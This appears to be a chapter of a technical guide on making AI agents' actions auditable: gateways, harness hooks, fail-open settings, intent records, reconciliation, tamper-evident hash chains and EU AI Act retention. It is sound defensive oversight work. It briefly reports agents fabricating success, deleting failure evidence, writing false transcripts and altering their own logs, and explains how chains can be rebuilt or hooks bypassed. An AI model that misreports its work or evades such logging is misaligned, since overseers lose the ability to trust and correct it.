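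These tokens usually expire quickly, so a long-lived job needs a way to get new ones. Auth0 sells a central store that keeps the user's permission, issues a fresh token for each run, and logs each retrieval. If the script attaches the same run ID to the retrieval and to its own log, the operator can match the entries in the two logs. Auth0 acknowledges that the store "does not fully solve the audit gap".

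Auth0 can also send an approval request to the user's phone. This works poorly for a script that runs while the user sleeps, but it would be more useful when an agent creates the job or changes its list of recipients.

Delegation has a drawback for permanent jobs. If user 1001 leaves the company and an administrator closes the account, the reminders should stop too. A job that serves the company rather than one user should probably have its own identity, with a responsible employee recorded in the inventory.

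### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST has not yet issued a standard for identifying agents. Its current effort began with *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence. The center asked what information an agent's identity needs, whether that information should be fixed or last only for a task, and how organisations should issue and revoke agents' keys. It also invited comments on auditing and non-repudiation (having enough evidence that someone cannot credibly deny an action). The comment period ended on 2 April.

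Steinder and Franke argue that an agent's identity should reflect its goal, model, tools and skills, because these affect what it does. SPIFFE, an existing standard for proving which program is making a request, does not cover these attributes. But if the identity changed with every task, a year of nightly reminder emails could come from hundreds of identities. A fixed job ID with a new run ID each night avoids this, and the record of each run can still include the model and the instruction.

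According to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the listing for a conference talk on 10 November, the concept paper received over 600 formal responses and NIST plans a project to demonstrate agent identification and authorisation. NIST has published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. The project's page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still gave its status as "Soliciting Comments" in November and described a draft project description as a later step. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", a term the page uses in place of AI.)

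In the meantime, NIST's blog post points organisations to existing standards such as OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE, and to short-lived credentials that permit only what the task needs. It also mentions Transaction Tokens, a specification still in development for carrying authorisation details along a chain of people and agents.

### Identifiers that a program reports about itself

A `traceparent` value doesn't prove who wrote it, because any program can log any well-formed value. Even an honest mistake can mislead the operator. For example, an agent asked for a second nightly job might copy the first cron line and change only the script name. Both jobs would then log the ID `late-reminders` and the same origin, so an operator tracing the second job's effects would find the wrong instruction.

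The identifier can also be correct but lead to a missing record. If the server that collects telemetry is unreachable, Anthropic's kit drops the data by default without reporting an error to the application. The file watcher's entry would then point to a tool execution with no stored record. Claude Code offers some help with missing identifiers. Its `parent.source` field shows whether a turn took its parent from the environment or started its own trace, so an operator can count the scheduled runs that arrived without an identifier.

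Operating systems generally rely on programs to report their own status truthfully, but Steinder and Franke warn that agents under pressure may invent a success or delete evidence of a failure. They take this claim from earlier research and did not test it themselves. Still, an agent that can edit the cron table can also change a job's ID or origin.

The operator can rely less on these reports by giving each job its own account and key. The kernel then records that account's user ID, even when the login ID is unset, and the mail provider checks the key. If the script's log lists one job but the provider's log shows another job's key, the key is better evidence, though another program may have copied it. Some newer tokens reduce that risk because a program using one must also prove that it holds a matching private key.

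Even with accurate identifiers, a trace records only which step started which, not what influenced the model. In the heartbeat experiments by Zhang and colleagues, tracing a misled answer would lead back to the user's question rather than to the planted post. Steinder and Franke describe the same difficulty within a single run, where an outdated memory read at step 3 causes a failure at step 18, and they note that OpenTelemetry spans do not record how fresh a memory is. Operators can trace such causes only if the harness stores a source and a date with every memory entry and logs which entries the agent reads.

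## Recording effects where they reach other systems

The nightly email script may not log its own actions, but each of its emails has to reach the mail provider. If the operator records requests on their way to the provider, the record doesn't depend on anyone having added logging to the script. It is complete only if the script has no other way to reach the provider. In the 1970s, computer security researchers worked out what that condition requires.

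### Complete mediation

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The checking mechanism had to be tamper-proof, run on every access and be small enough to test completely.

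Anderson also considered systems that suspend the check for some programs. Those programs then become part of the security mechanism, so they too must be tamper-proof and small enough to test. The hardware of one Honeywell computer of the time kept each user's program within its own area of memory but stopped checking while most of the operating system ran. The operating system was therefore part of the mechanism, and with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to test completely.

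Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed "complete mediation" among eight design principles. A system should check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. It needs a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and its designers should be sceptical of proposals to save time by reusing earlier results.

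Both works are about permission, but their reasoning also applies to logging. A log is complete if every effect passes through code that writes an entry. If the operator leaves the nightly script out of the normal recording because it is old and reliable, then by Anderson's reasoning the script becomes part of the logging system, and its own log needs the same protection and testing as the main one. The warning about reused results also applies, for example to the cached credentials in Anthropic's agent proxy.

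When ordinary logging fails, the missing entry is also hard to notice, because the email still arrives as usual. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a similar problem in access control. A mechanism that has to grant permission explicitly tends to fail by refusing access, and somebody soon complains, but one that only lists what to refuse tends to fail by allowing access, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

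### How a gateway records unlisted programs

A gateway can make the failure noticeable, provided that it alone holds the credentials. For the mail provider, the operator would set it up like this:

1. Create a new mail key and store it only in the gateway.
2. Change the chat agent and the known scripts so that they send their requests to the gateway.
3. Revoke the old key.

From then on, a program sends an email by making a request to the gateway and identifying itself with its per-job credential. The gateway records the request, adds the mail key and forwards the request to the provider. It then records the provider's response and passes it back to the program.

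If the nightly script is missing from the inventory, it will still use the old key, so before step 3 the operator should check for requests made with that key. After step 3, the script can send emails only through the gateway.

The arrangement also covers scripts written later. If an agent writes a new email script next month, the script will have to use the gateway because no settings file contains a working mail key. A gateway that accepts requests from any program on the machine will record the script's emails from its first run, though without a job name. A stricter gateway will refuse a program that has no credential of its own and record the refusal. Either way, the operator learns of the script without having to search for it.

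Apollo GraphQL sells a gateway of this kind for GraphQL, a language for requesting data from services. The company's *Audit Agent Activity* describes a monitoring page that lists every request that reaches the graph, the company's term for the connected services as a whole. Each row gives the time, the client, the tool, the operation, the service and what the client received. The page also lists requests that the gateway blocked, which a service's own log could not contain because they never reached the service.

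The page covers at most the last 30 days, and the export button saves only the requests loaded on the current page. An operator who treats one exported file as the month's record could miss most of the requests.

### Three assumptions to test

The argument for the gateway rests on assumptions that can stop being true without anyone deciding to change them.

| Assumption | An ordinary way for it to fail | How to test it |
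|---|---|---|
| Programs have no other network route | A firewall rule from an old project still allows direct connections | Try to reach the provider directly from each program's account |
| Nobody has a second copy of the key | An administrator pasted the new key into a script to fix an urgent problem | Search the provider's log for requests from any address except the gateway's |
| The request shows what it will do | One request starts a mailing to a stored list | Ask a colleague to describe ten effects from the gateway's records alone |

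Blocking the network route and controlling the key are both necessary. A key copied to an employee's laptop works whatever the server's firewall allows, and many effects need no key at all. The script in the AgentSpy example, which uploaded a user's login keys, could have sent them to a server that accepts files from anyone. Only a network rule forces that kind of traffic through the gateway.

The assumption about meaning is the hardest to satisfy. If the script sends the provider the request "send campaign 12", the gateway records one request, while the provider may send 3,000 emails. Apollo GraphQL's log labels an operation without a name as "Unnamed operation". It also records the shape of a response but not its values, so an operator could tell that an agent received customers' addresses but not which customers'. Omitting the values is a reasonable way to protect privacy, but it will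 sometimes hinder an investigation. A gateway that forwards encrypted traffic without decrypting it records even less, typically the destination, the time and the amount of data.

A gateway also creates risks. If it stops, every program behind it loses access to outside services, and anyone who breaks into it can use all the keys it holds. Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small is a good reason to limit the gateway to identifying, recording and forwarding requests. It should also run under an account that the agent can't use, and preferably on another machine.

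Finally, no gateway records effects that stay on the local machine. The file watcher's 35 changes never cross the network.

### Hooks inside the harness

Hooks can record some of those local effects. A hook is a program the harness runs at a set point in its loop, such as before a shell command or after a file edit. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes in detail how the company used hooks in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. Elastic had given hundreds of its developers an agent that could run shell commands on their laptops, and then realised it had no record of what the agent did.

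Elastic wrote a script of about 280 lines. Whenever a hook fires, Cursor passes the event's details to the script, which records the user, machine, tool, command and file path as a line in a local log file. A collector already installed on each laptop sends these lines to a central store. The script does not log prompts, file contents or model responses, which Elastic says made the rollout easier to explain to its engineers.

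In the two months after a rollout in May, Elastic collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines. The number of actions is probably smaller, because a successful shell command can trigger three of the hooks Elastic registered (one before the command, one after it and one for any successful tool call). Elastic's earlier list of MCP servers in use included only those people remembered to mention. The hooks detected more than 300, and 86% of them had only one or two users.

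Elastic also ran into two faults that stopped events from being recorded without raising an error. Cursor split the hook's file path at a space, so a script stored under `/Library/Application Support/` never ran. Cursor also read the hook settings only at start-up, so machines where it was already running sent no events, even though deployment was reported as successful on every machine. Cursor's documentation, *Hooks*, states that Cursor reloads changed settings automatically, but the two accounts may describe different versions or different settings files. Either way, an operator should wait for the first event from a machine before counting it as covered.

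Hook coverage differs between laptops and Cursor's cloud agents, which run on rented machines. Cloud agents sometimes begin with read-only turns, during which hooks do not run. They also do not run hooks from a user's home directory or hooks dedicated to MCP calls, although they do run the general hooks for tool calls.

The more basic limit is that a hook fires for the harness's own events. Cron doesn't ask Cursor before it starts a script.

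| Effect | Harness hook | Gateway |
|---|---|---|
| The chat agent edits a local file with its editing tool | Recorded | Not recorded |
| The chat agent sends an email with a tool | Recorded | Recorded |
| The nightly script sends an email | Not recorded | Recorded |
| The file watcher changes a local file | Not recorded | Not recorded |

An operator who needs the last row has to use kernel records or change the watcher. Elastic acknowledges that a developer with administrator rights can also remove the hooks, and suggests comparing the events with an osquery inventory. A machine that has Cursor installed but sends no events should be checked.

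### When a hook fails

Before running a shell command, Cursor waits for the hook to return "allow", "deny" or "ask". Elastic's script always returns "allow" before it accesses the log file. If the script crashes without returning a response, Cursor runs the command anyway by default, which engineers call failing open. Elastic chose this behavior so that the worst result of a bug in the script is "a missing log line rather than a blocked engineer".

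Claude Code also usually lets an action proceed when a hook fails. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, a hook that exits with code 2 blocks the action, but code 1, which Unix programs conventionally use for failure, normally doesn't. If a hook reaches its time limit, by default ten minutes for a shell command hook, Claude Code cancels it and the tool call continues through the usual permission checks. If somebody mistypes the path to the script, the hook never runs and the work continues, though the user may see an error notice in the transcript.

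Operators can set both Cursor and Claude Code to stop an action if the hook crashes, times out or returns invalid output. Cursor's setting is `failClosed`, which is off by default. Claude Code version 2.1.295 added `onFailure`, which the operator can set to `"block"`.

These settings can't help if the harness never calls the hook. In Claude Code, an operator can use a pattern to limit a hook to certain tools. The pattern `mcp__memory__.*` matches every tool on an MCP server called "memory", but `mcp__memory` matches none of them, though it looks as if it should. Using the wrong pattern doesn't cause a failure, so it doesn't trigger `onFailure`. A hook meant for auditing should have no pattern, so that it runs for every tool.

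A script that answers "allow" before it writes the log entry can permit an action and then fail to record it because the disk is full. On Linux machines, Elastic installs its script with a command that reports success even when a write fails. If the operator wants to block unlogged actions, the script has to write the entry before it answers and report an error if the write fails.

### Whether work should stop

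Elastic lets work continue because developers uninstall tools that slow them down, and an uninstalled hook records nothing. Stopping work also causes problems when the fault lies elsewhere. *Agent Shell hard-locks*, a user's bug report on Cursor's forum, describes Cursor intermittently failing to start hooks. Because the user had set the hook to fail closed, the agent couldn't run any shell commands, often for minutes at a time, even though nothing was wrong with the commands.

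HashiCorp takes the opposite position for Vault, its software for storing passwords and keys. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, Vault does not respond to a request if none of its audit destinations can record it, because ignoring such failures "opens an avenue for attack". An attacker who can break the log could otherwise work unobserved. However, this policy means that a logging fault can cause an outage. *Recover blocked audit devices* gives the example of a network failure between Vault and an audit destination, which can stop Vault from responding until it can write to the destination again.

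With a second destination, Vault continues if one rejects a write, as long as the other accepts it. But if a write to either destination hangs, requests hang too. A backup network destination therefore protects against a failed write elsewhere but adds another connection that can hang.

US government guidance lets each organisation choose what a system does when logging fails. NIST's control, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AU-5*, requires an alert to named people within a set time, plus any further action the organisation has chosen, such as shutting the system down or overwriting the oldest records. A stricter variant, reproduced in Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*, requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation, unless another way of logging exists.

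That exception is the most useful part for agents, because the gateway can write to its own disk when the central log is unreachable and needs to stop only if the disk fails too. Which actions should stop at that point depends on their effects. On most projects, letting an agent read source code for an hour without a log does little harm, but sending customer emails without a log is worse than sending them an hour late. Cursor and Claude Code both set failure behaviour for each hook, so an operator can block tools that send messages or move money and let file reads continue.

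An update can change whether a failed hook allows or blocks an action, whatever the operator chose. One user reported in *beforeShellExecution hook* that Cursor 2.5.17 allowed a command when a hook returned a malformed response, and a reply on the forum agreed that failing open is "the wrong default" for security hooks. Another user complained in *Hooks no longer accept null and failed closed* that, from about version 3.4.17, Cursor blocked the action when a hook returned an empty response, which it used to treat as permission. Each is a single user's report, but they are enough reason to repeat the test after each update.

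### Writing down the intention first

Even when the logger works, a crash at the wrong moment can leave the log wrong. If the script sends an email and then writes the entry, a crash between the two steps leaves the email unrecorded. If it writes the entry first, the log may show an email that was never sent.

The usual solution is to write two entries with a shared ID. The program writes an intent record before the effect, for example "about to send reminder 17 to customer 4302", and a result record afterward with the provider's response. It has to confirm that the intent record is on disk before it sends anything, because a crash would erase an entry still in memory.

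| When the crash happens | What the log contains | Did the email go out? |
|---|---|---|
| Before the intent record | Nothing | No |
| After the intent record, before the request | Intent only | No |
| After the provider accepts, before the result record | Intent only | Yes |
| After the result record | Intent and result | Yes |

The two middle rows leave identical logs, so an intent record without a result means the effect may have happened, and the operator has to ask the provider. This is still much better than having no entry, because the operator knows which email to ask about. The script shouldn't simply try again, since the customer might get the same reminder twice. Some services prevent this by accepting an ID with each request and ignoring repeats with the same ID.

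A gateway can write both records for a program. If the nightly script crashes after making its request, the gateway still receives the provider's response and records it. The ambiguity remains only when the gateway or its connection to the provider fails between the two records.

Hooks can produce the same before-and-after pairs, but the operator has to register a hook for each entry. Elastic's published settings record shell commands and MCP calls before and after they run, but record file edits only afterwards. If the laptop loses power just after an edit, the file may have changed without an entry. Cursor's general `preToolUse` hook, which runs before every tool call, would supply the missing entry.

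An intent record can go unpaired without a crash. A user may refuse permission after the hook has logged the command. Claude Code's Monitor tool can also start shell commands. From version 2.1.314, a "before" hook limited to Bash, the ordinary shell tool, runs for those commands too, but the matching "after" hook does not. A log built from these two hooks would therefore regularly show commands that seem never to have finished.

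### Comparing the main log with outside records

Intent records improve the log entries of programs that pass through the logger but provide no information about programs that bypass it. To detect those programs, the operator needs reconciliation, which means comparing the log with an independent record of the same effects.

In the four-program system, the main log lists 120 effects for the day. The operator collects the mail provider's, the customer database's and the other outside services' own records, which list 100 effects. The operator then matches the two lists entry by entry and finds 60 effects on both.

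| | On the outside lists | Not on the outside lists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the main log | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Not in the main log | 40 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Total | 100 | Unknown | Unknown |

The 40 effects that appear only on the outside lists are the most valuable result, because they are real effects that the main log missed and the operator can look into each one. Here they are 30 emails sent by the script and ten database changes made by the web request handler.

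The 60 effects that appear only in the main log are harder to interpret. Most are probably local file changes, which no outside service could list. But if the main log shows a sent email that the provider has no record of, the agent may have reported sending an email that was never sent.

The two lists together show at least 160 effects. To estimate how many appear in neither, the operator can use ecologists' method for counting fish. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of the fish in the lake.

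The outside services listed 60 of the main log's 120 effects, or 50%. If they also listed 50% of all effects, and they listed 100, then there were 200 in total. In general:

estimated total = (entries on list A × entries on list B) / entries on both = 120 × 100 / 60 = 200

Subtracting the 160 known effects leaves an estimated 40 on neither list. The estimate is exactly right in this example, where the missing effects are the file watcher's 35 changes and five local changes by the web request handler.

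But the estimate is right only by luck, because the method assumes that being on one list makes an effect neither more nor less likely to be on the other. That assumption holds here only because the outside services happened to list half of the chat session's effects (60 of 120) and half of everyone else's (40 of 80).

On another day, the chat session might again cause 120 effects and the other programs 80. This time the chat agent works more through outside services, which list 80 of its effects. The watcher makes 60 local changes, so the outside services list only 20 effects from the other programs. The outside total is again 100, but the overlap is now 80, and the formula gives 120 × 100 / 80 = 150, although the true total is still 200. The operator knows of 140 effects and would conclude that about 10 are missing, when 60 are.

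The estimate is too low because both lists tend to include the same actions. The chat agent's calls to outside services tend to appear on both, while a background program's local changes appear on neither. If the chat agent mostly edits local files and the scripts mostly send emails, the overlap is small and the estimate is too high. With no overlap, the formula divides by zero. The operator can't determine from the two lists alone which of these situations applies.

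Two logs with a common source are the worst case. Suppose the operator compares the main log with a dashboard fed by the same harness, and both contain the same 120 entries and miss the same 80 effects. The formula gives a total of 120 × 120 / 120 = 120, which wrongly suggests perfect coverage.

Matching errors also affect the estimate. If clocks disagree or a service shortens its request IDs, ten true matches might fail, which would reduce the overlap to 50 and raise the estimate from 200 to 240. Matching is much more reliable when the gateway attaches a request ID and the service keeps it.

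For some kinds of effect, the operator can measure the main log's coverage directly. The mail provider, for example, should have a record of every email sent through the company's account. If it lists 50 for the day and the main log has 20 of them, the log covers 40% of those emails. It is better to make this comparison for each service that keeps a good record and to use the two-list estimate only as a rough warning about the rest. That estimate can give the operator a reason to search further when it is high, but not a reason to stop when it is low.

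### One marked action by every route

An operator can cause effects deliberately so that the total is known. The operator performs one harmless action through every route that can launch work, puts a different marker in each, and counts how many markers appear in each record. Elastic did a small version of this test for Cursor's command-line agent by asking it to say hello and then checking that the last line of the log came from the command-line route.

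For the four-program system, with the mail provider and the customer database both behind the gateway, the results should look like this:

| Launch route | Marked action | In the main log | In the gateway's log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat session | Email to a test mailbox with the subject TEST-01 | Yes | Yes |
| Cron | Email to the same mailbox with the subject TEST-02 | No | Yes |
| File watcher | Change to a local file named TEST-03 | No | No |
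| Web request handler | Change to a test customer named TEST-04 | No | Yes |

The main log contains one of the four markers, and the gateway's log contains three. The operator can use these results to find and fix the routes that have no record. The operator should also check that each action took place, because a missing marker is not evidence of a gap in the log if, for example, the email never arrived.

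Each test action has to start the same way as the real work. If an administrator runs the email script by hand instead of waiting until 2 a.m., the script inherits the administrator's login ID and environment, and it may produce records that the cron job never would. A temporary entry in the crontab of the user who owns the real job, set to run a few minutes later, is a fairer test. A system that can start actions in several ways needs a separate marker for each. An OpenClaw installation, for instance, would need one for a scheduled job, one for a heartbeat turn and one for an incoming web request.

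The operator can use the same test to check what happens when logging fails. The operator stops the log collector, sends another marked action by each route and notes whether it goes through. If the gateway is meant to hold customer emails until it can record them, TEST-05 should not reach the mailbox until the collector is running again. If the email arrives at once, the operator should look for its entry in the gateway's local file. If there is no entry, the gateway is failing open.

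## Showing that records are complete and unaltered

The marked actions tell the operator which routes produce log entries today. If a customer complains about an email six months from now, the operator will also have to show that nobody has altered the log in the meantime. That involves three separate properties. Suppose the gateway logs the nightly script's 30 emails:

| Property | What it means for the emails | How to check it |
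|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed an entry | The entry for customer 4302 still has its original time and recipient | A hash chain and an outside witness |
| Nobody removed an entry | Every entry the gateway wrote is still there | A hash chain and an outside witness |
| Every effect produced an entry | The gateway wrote an entry for each email | Comparison with the mail provider's records |

Cryptography can reveal changed and removed entries. It can't reveal an email that never had an entry.

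### A chain of three entries

A hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of characters, called a hash. The same text always gives the same hash, a small change gives a completely different one, and in practice nobody can find two texts with the same hash. Real hashes are long (64 characters for SHA-256, a common function), so this example uses invented four-character ones.

In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

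| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:00:00.1 sent reminder to customer 4301 | `0000` | `7c1e` |
| 2 | 02:00:00.2 sent reminder to customer 4302 | `7c1e` | `b29a` |
| 3 | 02:00:00.3 sent reminder to customer 4303 | `b29a` | `4f60` |

The recorder computes each entry's hash from its content and the previous entry's hash. If someone changes the customer number in entry 2, the entry no longer hashes to `b29a`. Replacing entry 2's hash doesn't hide the change, because entry 3 still refers to `b29a`. Deleting entry 2 also leaves a mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow an entry whose hash is `7c1e`.

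Deleting entry 3 leaves no mismatch at all. No later entry refers to it, so the two remaining entries form a valid chain.

Brian Kuan's halo-record, an open-source recorder for agents, works this way. According to its page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, the recorder first converts each record to a standard layout, so that two programs get the same hash from the same data, and then applies SHA-256. Anyone with the file can repeat the calculation without a key.

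### Rebuilding the chain

Computing the hashes requires no key, so anyone who holds the file can rebuild the chain as easily as they can check it. They can delete entry 2, change the previous hash in entry 3 to `7c1e`, and compute a new hash for entry 3, say `91d8`. A later check would find no errors in the two remaining entries.

Digital signatures stop outsiders from doing this, but not someone who holds both the records and the signing key. In GitHub notes on a similar recorder, one developer points out that an operator could discard a run, rewrite its events and sign the result again.

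A customer who receives an operator's log can't rule out that the operator forged it, even though most operators don't intend to. An agent or intruder with the operator's file permissions could also forge it.

### What a witness can detect

A witness is someone outside the log holder's control who regularly stores two values, the number of entries and the latest hash. In the example, the witness stores 3 and `4f60`. The operator can then compare the log with those values:

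| What happens next | Is the chain valid? | Does it match the witness's values? |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits entry 2 and rebuilds the chain | Yes | No, the hash differs |
| Someone deletes entry 2 and rebuilds the chain | Yes | No, the count and the hash differ |
| Someone deletes entry 3 | Yes | No, the count and the hash differ |
| The script emails customer 4304 without logging it | Yes | Yes |

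The log can keep growing between checks. If it later has ten entries, the operator recomputes the chain through entry 3 and compares the resulting hash with `4f60`.

The witness can reveal deleted entries but not the unlogged email, because both of its values come from the entries. To find emails that never had an entry, the operator still needs to reconcile the log with the mail provider's records. Halo-record's PyPI page is misleading on this point. It correctly warns that an operator could delete a bad day's records or never write them, but it presents the witness as the remedy for both and calls the result of the comparison a "completeness verdict". Help Net Security's *Halo-record* repeats this reasoning.

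An entry is also unprotected until the witness next stores its values. If the witness does this every hour on the hour, someone could alter most of the 2 a.m. entries at 2:30 without detection. A shorter interval adds little overhead, because the witness receives only a number and a hash, not the entries.

Who should run the witness depends on whom the operator needs to convince. The operator can check whether an agent has altered the log by running a witness on a separate machine that the agent can't reach. A customer has no reason to trust that witness, because the operator could rewrite both records, so convincing a customer requires a witness run by someone independent of the operator. Kuan has a commercial interest in this argument, since he hopes to fund halo-record by selling a hosted witness service, but the argument is sound. He also told Help Net Security that adopters are mostly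 engineers and security researchers trying the software out, so there is little experience of how it performs in regular use.

There is also no agreed format. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, has received several current proposals for signed or chained agent records. One of them, *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), acknowledges that neither signing nor chaining is new. Another draft submitted to the IETF treats the logging service as untrusted and has witnesses publish their signatures where that service can't control them.

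### Checking a large log

Checking a simple chain means working through every entry, which becomes slow as the log grows. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach considered a log of 80 million events. Proving that one event was still there could take 800 MB of data with an ordinary chain, but took 3 KB with their method.

The logger arranges the hashes in a tree. It hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains at the top. In a log of eight entries, someone who knows the top hash can check that an entry is in the log with only three other hashes: those of its neighbour, the neighbouring pair and the other half of the log. Doubling the log adds one hash to this proof, so checking one entry among 80 million takes about 27. The logger can also prove that today's tree contains everything in last week's,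 without sending all the entries.

Crosby and Wallach assume that the logger itself may be dishonest, so their method depends on frequent auditing. If a dishonest logger knows that nobody will check an entry, it can alter that entry undetected. It could also show different versions of the log to different auditors, so auditors must compare the top hashes they received. An operator who gives records to both a customer and a regulator should expect them to compare these hashes.

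Their guarantee applies to an event "once correctly inserted", so it doesn't cover unlogged effects either.

### Keeping the agent away from its own log

An agent can go wrong, or fall under an attacker's control, after months of normal work. Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998) describes how to protect the entries written before then by adding a secret key to the chain. The machine uses the key to compute a code for each entry, then replaces the key with its hash and destroys the old key.

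Nobody can run a hash function backwards. An attacker who takes over after entry 3 would get the key for entry 4 but couldn't work out the earlier keys needed to produce valid codes for altered versions of entries 1 to 3. A trusted machine that knows the starting key can recompute all the later keys and check every code.

Schneier and Kelsey acknowledge that once an attacker takes over the machine, it will log whatever the attacker wants. Their method also can't prevent deletion, only make it detectable once the trusted machine receives the log. They add that the problem disappears if a reliable, fast connection to a trusted machine is always available, because the logging machine can send each entry there immediately. Most servers that run agents now have such a connection, so sending the entries away is usually better.

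In early 2026, OpenClaw did not protect its audit log from a compromised agent by default. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, examined the source code as of 5 March and found that OpenClaw kept the log in an ordinary `logs/` directory, where a compromised agent could overwrite or delete entries. OpenClaw could isolate the agent in a Docker container, but this was off by default. Ge examined only the code and did not report trying to alter a log on a running system. The audit ledger that OpenClaw documented in July may work differently, so operators should check their own version.

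On Linux, running `test -w` from the agent's account on the log file and then on its folder shows whether the agent can write to either. The folder matters because its permissions normally determine who can delete the files in it. An agent that can write to the folder could replace a log file that it can't edit.

Moving the log protects old entries, but the agent may still control what new ones contain:

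| Arrangement | Entries already in the log | New entries |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's account writes to a local file | The agent can change or delete them | The agent can write false ones |
| The agent's account sends entries to another machine that only accepts additions | The agent can't reach them | The agent can send false ones |
| A gateway with its own account records requests on another machine | The agent can't reach them | The gateway writes what it received |

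The last arrangement gives the strongest evidence because the agent neither stores nor writes the entries. It can still send a request with a misleading description, but the log will contain the request it actually sent. The separation also has to extend to passwords and keys. If the agent has the administrator's key for the company's cloud account, a log on another machine in that account is no safer.

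METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 7% of the agent transcripts it evaluated from a real incident were false in places, always on a small scale.

Ge recommends a store that accepts only additions, backed by write-once storage such as Amazon's S3 Object Lock in compliance mode, which blocks deletion until a set date. But Ge's prototype used local files, so the paper doesn't test this arrangement.

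### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, a classification that depends largely on what the system is for. An agent that ranks job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness would normally count, but one that only reminds customers about late payments probably wouldn't.

| Article | Whom it binds | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Providers, who develop the system or market it under their own name | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
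| 19 | Providers | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployers, who use the system in their work | Keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires the system to be able to record events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after the system is on the market, and to the deployer's monitoring of its operation. It doesn't require an entry for every effect or mention protection against tampering. For remote biometric identification, the log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, any input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

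Six months is the minimum time to keep the logs. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19* requires a period appropriate to the system's purpose, so a recruitment system whose applicants can complain after a year may need to keep them longer. Other law, particularly on data protection, can set a different period. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documentation that financial services law already requires.

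The default retention periods for OpenClaw's audit ledger and AWS's event history are too short for such a system, and even the 180 days of Anthropic's audit log export fall a few days short of six months. A deployer relying on any of these would have to copy the entries elsewhere before they expired.

According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often can't prove that those policies cover a particular AI system, or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs. Adding a retention period and a contact person to each inventory entry would help with both.

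None of these duties applies yet. The National Law Review gives 2 August 2026 as the original date for stand-alone high-risk systems, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it:

| System | New date |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit assessment | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 |

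A system already in use on the relevant date falls under these rules only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not the design changes. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, because the new dates are fixed and don't depend on when technical standards are ready.

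### Long retention, privacy and cost

Logs are worth keeping longer than the law requires because problems with background jobs can surface late. Six months of logs may cover only two runs of a quarterly job, too few to show when its behaviour changed. An operator also can't know in advance which entry a future dispute will depend on.

But keeping a long log is also risky. If an agent's command includes a password, the harness may log both, and anyone who can read the log can use the password for as long as it works. Prompts and tool results may contain customers' addresses, complaints or medical details, and the longer the operator keeps them, the more a thief can take in a single breach.

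Halo-record reduces this risk by storing a hash and a redacted summary of each tool's arguments instead of the arguments themselves. According to Help Net Security, the redaction matches common formats of secrets and personal data, so it could miss a password that looks like an ordinary word. Hashes don't reliably hide short values either. If customer numbers have four digits, someone can hash all 10,000 possibilities and see which one matches, unless the recorder mixes a secret value into the calculation.

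Redaction also weakens the evidence. If the operator suspects that an email went to customer 4302, they can use a hash to confirm it, but they can't easily recover an unknown message text from a hash.

EU data protection law generally requires organisations to delete personal data that they no longer need. But removing a customer's name from entry 2 of a hash chain causes the same mismatch as tampering, and write-once storage may not allow the removal at all. The operator can avoid the problem by putting only a random reference number in the chained entry and keeping the name in an ordinary database. After the name is deleted, the chain is still valid and shows that the script sent a reminder at 2 a.m., but not to whom.

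Schneier and Kelsey encrypt each log entry and compute the hash chain from the encrypted text, so an auditor can check the whole log but read only the kinds of entry that the trusted machine allows.

An operator can also delete old entries without making the rest impossible to check. Crosby and Wallach's method lets a logger delete events under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted no others. With a simple chain, the operator can delete everything up to and including an entry whose hash the witness has stored. The first remaining entry still contains that hash, which the operator can compare with the witness's copy.

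Storage cost depends mostly on the kind of record. If each of the 200 daily effects in the four-program system has a 1 KB intent record and a 1 KB result record, a year of them takes about 146 MB, so cost is no reason to delete them early. A busy server that logs every program start and file access will produce far more. Crosby and Wallach calculated that their fastest configuration, at 10,500 events a second, could log 1.1 TB a week, or about 29 TB in six months, though few agent systems produce that much.

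It therefore makes sense to set a separate period for each kind of record. These are reasonable starting points for the four-program system, though none of them comes from a standard:

| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Effects, without personal details | Two years | They take little space and help with late complaints |
| Names, prompts and message texts | Three months | They carry most of the privacy risk |
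| Kernel records | One month | They take the most space |
| The witness's counts and hashes | As long as the entries they cover | The operator can't check those entries without them |

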